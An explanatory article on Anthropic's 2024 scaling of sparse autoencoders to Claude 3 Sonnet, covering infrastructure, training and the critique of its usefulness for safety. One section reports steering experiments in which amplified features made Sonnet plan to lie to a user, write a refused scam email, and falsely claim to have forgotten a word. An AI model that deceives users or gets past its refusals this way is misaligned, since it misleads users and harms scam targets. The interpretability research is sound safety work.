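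In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features.

### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team took its activations halfway through Sonnet from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. The residual stream is smaller than the layers of neurons the team had studied before, so training on it takes less computation. The researchers chose the middle of the model because they expected it to contain abstract concepts. They also suspected that large models spread some features over several layers. The residual stream combines the contributions of earlier layers, though not those of later ones. Hoagy Cunningham, with Templeton's help, tested the switch to the residual stream before the team relied on it.

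| Features in the SAE | Dead at the end of training | Features still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

On average, each SAE used fewer than 300 features per token, and its reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. For the largest SAE, 300 is less than one in 100,000 of its features.

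Dead features were the main disappointment. The largest SAE had eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones, so most of its weights did nothing useful. A month earlier, the same team had reported that fewer than 1% of features died with its new training recipe. The team counted a feature as dead if it didn't activate in a sample of 10 million tokens, so some of these features may only have been rare. A feature that activates on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of not activating in such a sample. But rarity seems unlikely to account for 22 million features, and the team expected better training to reduce the number. It later set the starting biases so that about 10,000 features respond to each activation at first, and added a penalty that gives inactive features a gradient.

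### Managing the jobs

Making an SAE takes a chain of jobs on a computing cluster. These jobs collect activations, shuffle them, train the SAE and prepare its feature pages, and each step has to wait for the one before. Researchers also want to reuse work. For example, three SAEs trained with different L1 penalties can share one shuffled dataset.

The team built an orchestration framework to run such chains automatically. Conerly, Templeton and Henighan did the initial design, and Henighan made a prototype. Jonathan Marcus then built the core of the version used for Sonnet. Templeton added a way to run only some of the jobs in a chain, and Marcus and Brian Chen built a web page for tracking progress.

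Conerly also persuaded the team to train a standard set of SAEs regularly, and he and Marcus built the system for doing so. Researchers could compare their experiments with these runs and notice when a code change had accidentally made results worse. Such checks matter more for SAEs than for most software because a bug may make the features slightly worse without causing an error.

### Collecting and shuffling the activations

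Templeton and Conerly scaled up the collection of activations. They haven't described their collector in detail, but the interpretability company Goodfire has explained why collecting activations from a large model is hard. Its *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting them from Kimi K2, which is so large that Goodfire's engineers had to split it across eight GPUs. To keep the GPUs busy, their software joins tokens from many texts into one long list and cuts long texts into pieces that it processes separately. The collector therefore has to keep track of which text and token each activation came from.

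Marcus, with Conerly's help, built the shuffle, which Anthropic described in a June 2024 post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. According to a summary of the post in *Enterprise AI Analysis*, by the consultancy OwnYourAI.com, the team had 100 terabytes of activations to shuffle. Its first method reread the whole dataset for every chunk of shuffled output, which eventually took days. The team replaced it with a shuffle in several passes, spread over many machines. Strad, summarising the researchers' recorded discussion, gives the amount of data in petabytes and reports that shuffling increasingly delayed experiments until a redesign was worth the time.

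The first method is wasteful because it rereads all the data for every chunk of output. If each machine could hold 100 gigabytes in memory (an invented figure), the output would have 1,000 chunks, and reading 100 terabytes for each one would add up to 100 petabytes.

A shuffle for data that don't fit in memory can work in two steps instead:

1. Read the activations in their original order and send each one to one of 1,000 piles, chosen at random.
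2. Load one pile at a time into memory, shuffle it and write it out.

The two-step shuffle reads the data only twice, for a total of 200 terabytes. For example, with three activations from each of three texts, a, b and c, and room in memory for four, the first step might produce the piles (a2, b1, c3), (a1, b3, c1, c2) and (a3, b2). Shuffling each pile could then give the final order c3, a2, b1, b3, c1, a1, c2, b2, a3. Activations from the start of the dataset would always come first in their pile without the second step, and could never move far from where they started without the first. Together, the two steps make every possible order equally likely.

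The piles vary only slightly in size because each holds millions of activations, so the machines need just a little spare memory. If a pile is still too big to load, the machines can scatter it again, so the method can handle more data by adding passes. In this example, a second round would make a million piles, enough for 100 petabytes.

After the shuffle, the activations have to reach the accelerators fast enough that training doesn't stall waiting for data. Conerly and Templeton optimized this step as well.

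### Splitting one SAE across many cards

Anthropic has not published the width of Sonnet's residual stream. If it were 5,000, the largest SAE would have 2 × 5,000 × 33.6 million weights, or about 336 billion. Training it at 16 bytes per weight would take about 5.4 terabytes of memory. A GPU with 80 gigabytes could hold about 1.5% of that.

Templeton implemented tensor parallelism, which splits the network's weight matrices across cards. The simplest way to use many cards is to put a full copy of the network on each and give every copy different data, but that can't work if a copy doesn't fit on one card. Anthropic hasn't specified how it divided the matrices, but the natural way is to give each card a share of the features, along with those features' encoder weights and decoder directions.

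Each card then receives the whole activation and works out how active its own features are, without needing anything from the others. It multiplies those feature activations by its own decoder directions to get a partial reconstruction. With K cards, the full reconstruction is

x̂ = b_d + W_d⁽¹⁾f⁽¹⁾ + W_d⁽²⁾f⁽²⁾ + … + W_d⁽ᴷ⁾f⁽ᴷ⁾

where W_d⁽¹⁾ and f⁽¹⁾ are the decoder directions and feature activations on the first card, and so on.

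Suppose the activation is (5, 4.5) and b_d is zero. One card has a feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 2, so its partial reconstruction is (2, 0). Another has a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 5, which gives (3, 4). Neither is close to the activation, but their sum, (5, 4), is. Every card needs that sum to compute the remaining error, (0, 0.5), which determines how the card should adjust its own weights.

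This arrangement requires fairly little communication between the cards. In this example, they add up lists of 5,000 numbers for each activation, no matter how many million features the SAE has.

### A new loss and a way to divide the compute

Trenton Bricken proposed weighting each feature's L1 penalty by the length of its decoder direction d_i, and Conerly and Templeton confirmed that this helped. Training minimises

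‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i‖d_i‖

so a feature with activation 2 and length 1 costs exactly as much as one with activation 1 and length 2. After training, the team scales every direction back to length 1 and adjusts the encoder to match, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

The researchers also scaled all activations by one constant, so that the same λ would have roughly the same effect on models of different sizes. They used λ = 5 for Sonnet. The choice of λ is a tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy. When Anthropic trained SAEs with 131,072 features on the residual stream of a four-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 10 reduced the average number of active features from 82 to 9, but the share of the model's loss that the SAEs recovered fell from 96% to 84%.

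The team then had to decide how many features to train and for how long. Compute is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so a fixed compute budget allows either a large dictionary with short training or a smaller one with longer training. Jack Lindsey, Conerly and Henighan trained SAEs with many combinations and found the one with the lowest loss at each budget.

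As compute increased, the lowest loss fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced it by about the same proportion. The best number of features and the best number of training steps also followed power laws, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. As a hypothetical example, if the best number of features grew as the 0.6 power of compute and the best number of steps as the 0.4 power, the best run with 100 times as much compute would use about 16 times as many features and 6.3 times as many steps. The best learning rate fell as compute increased, and the team extrapolated that trend to choose rates to try in its larger runs.

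These trends let the team choose the length of the 34-million-feature run without several expensive trial runs. But the trends describe only the loss. In small tests, the team found that a low loss usually went with interpretable features, and it warned that this might not hold at larger scales. The best allocation for reducing the loss also left 65% of the features in the largest dictionary dead, so it clearly wasn't the best use of them.

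### Displaying millions of features

Templeton, Marcus and Conerly scaled up the software that prepares the feature pages, and Chen and Adam Pearce built the interface for browsing them. According to the OwnYourAI.com summary, the task involved millions of features and 100 million data points, which the team handled by repeatedly splitting the data and combining the results.

For the largest SAE, a complete table would have about 3.4 quadrillion entries. Since fewer than 300 features are active on an average token, at most about 30 billion entries are above zero. Software can skip the zeros and divide the text among many machines. To find the 20 strongest examples of a feature, each machine keeps the 20 strongest from its share of the text, and a later step picks the 20 strongest from the combined results. This can't miss anything, because an example among the 20 strongest overall must also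 be among the 20 strongest on its own machine. Anthropic's pipeline may differ, but any such system has to collect results by text and then regroup them by feature.

### Hume and the safety-relevant features

Templeton and colleagues credit Hume as one of eight people who found the safety-relevant features in the Sonnet paper, with Lindsey, Alex Tamkin, Monte MacDiarmid, Francesco Mosconi, Daniel Freeman, Esin Durmus and Joshua Batson. They don't say who found which features, and they don't list Hume in any of the infrastructure credits. He had been leading performance work elsewhere in the company since at least the previous December, so his work on the paper was probably a small part of his job.

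The group found features for deception, power-seeking, flattery, backdoors in computer code, biological weapons and scam emails, among others. It usually found them by running a few well-chosen prompts through the model and seeing which features activated.

Lindsey led the experiments that tested whether such features affect what Sonnet writes. The team fixed a feature at a chosen value c and left everything else in the activation alone, including the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. For a direction of length 1, this amounts to

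x′ = x + (c − f_i)d_i

at every token. When the team set a feature for secrecy to five times its highest normal value, Sonnet planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. With a scam-email feature at ten times its maximum, it wrote a scam email that it would otherwise have refused to write.

In one experiment, amplifying a feature for internal conflict made Sonnet more honest. The researchers asked Sonnet to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed it had. The feature was active just before this answer. When they raised the feature to twice its maximum value, Sonnet gave the word and explained that it could not forget it.

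These experiments show that the features affect behaviour, at least when set to unusually high values. Templeton and colleagues did not conclude more than this, because a model trained on many stories about betrayal should have a feature for betrayal, and representing the concept of lying does not mean that the model lies. They thought it more important to learn when such features become active in ordinary use than that they exist.

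### Casper's objection

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published ten predictions about the paper two weeks before it came out. In *EIS XIII* (2024), he praised its experiments but wrote that it had fallen short of his expectations. He was beginning to worry that Anthropic's interpretability research was better explained by "safety washing" than by practical safety work. He objected that impressive demonstrations of features don't show that the method helps make models safer.

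A commenter on Burget's *quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity* responded to this kind of criticism by saying that the point of the paper was scale, and that it was unproductive to fault it for not solving a different problem. That is fair to the paper, since many researchers had doubted that SAEs would work on a large model at all, but it doesn't answer Casper's question about whether SAEs are useful.

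The paper's main evidence on whether SAEs steer a model better than simpler methods is a small comparison. The team took seven cases in which changing a feature had worked and tried to get the same effect without an SAE. It averaged the model's activations on one or two relevant examples, subtracted the average on one or two unrelated ones, and added the difference to the model's activations. This worked about as well as the feature in two cases and failed in the other five. The choice of cases favored features, and the team acknowledged that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples. It saw the main advantage of SAEs as finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

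The compute required is another obstacle to practical use. Better engineering had made a 34-million-feature SAE possible, but Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features. They expected that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. They called this untenable and wanted far more efficient algorithms, perhaps ones that use only part of the SAE for each activation or learn rare features from less data.

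### OpenAI's design

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a similar study in June 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its features were dead.

The OpenAI team's SAE replaces the L1 penalty with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the highest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. The team also split its SAE across many GPUs, but TopK requires extra communication between them, because finding the highest activations overall means comparing features on different GPUs. An advantage of TopK is that the number of active features is known in advance, and the team wrote GPU code that skips the zeros in most of the calculations.

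OpenAI's low share of dead features is probably due largely to an extra loss term, which trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. OpenAI also initialized the encoder with the same directions as the decoder, but Anthropic did too, so this is unlikely to explain the difference. A closer comparison is difficult because the two teams studied different models.

OpenAI's batches were also much larger, at 131,072 tokens compared with Anthropic's usual 2,048 or 4,096. With 64-token passages, a batch that size covers 2,048 passages even without shuffling. An unshuffled batch of 4,096 tokens, with 250 from each text as in Anthropic's 2023 dataset, would cover only about 16. Large batches therefore provide some of the variety that shuffling would, though researchers disagree about how much training efficiency would still be lost without shuffling.

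### After 2024

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in a model but not how the model produced them. In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described circuit tracing in the Transformer Circuits Thread. This method follows how features in earlier layers influence those in later layers and the output. Anthropic has used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku to study how the model plans, combines several facts to answer a question, and sometimes gives reasoning that doesn't match what it computed. Templeton, Marcus, Conerly and Henighan co-wrote the methods paper, but Hume did not.

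Anthropic has since developed natural language autoencoders, which train Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. People or another model have to examine many examples to work out what each SAE feature means, whereas a natural language autoencoder produces a description directly, which researchers then have to check for accuracy. Anthropic's researchers still use SAEs. In one recent experiment, they trained one on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn, and its features captured what the turn was about better than those of an ordinary SAE.

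The engineering problems have grown along with the methods. In the 2026 version of its job advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic compares training dictionary-learning models to training language models, with computing jobs that run across thousands of chips. It lists collecting and shuffling petabytes of activations among typical projects and describes engineering as a bottleneck for the research. Anthropic also reports using interpretability in safety audits of its most advanced models, the kind of practical work that Casper had found missing. The advertisement gives no results from those audits.
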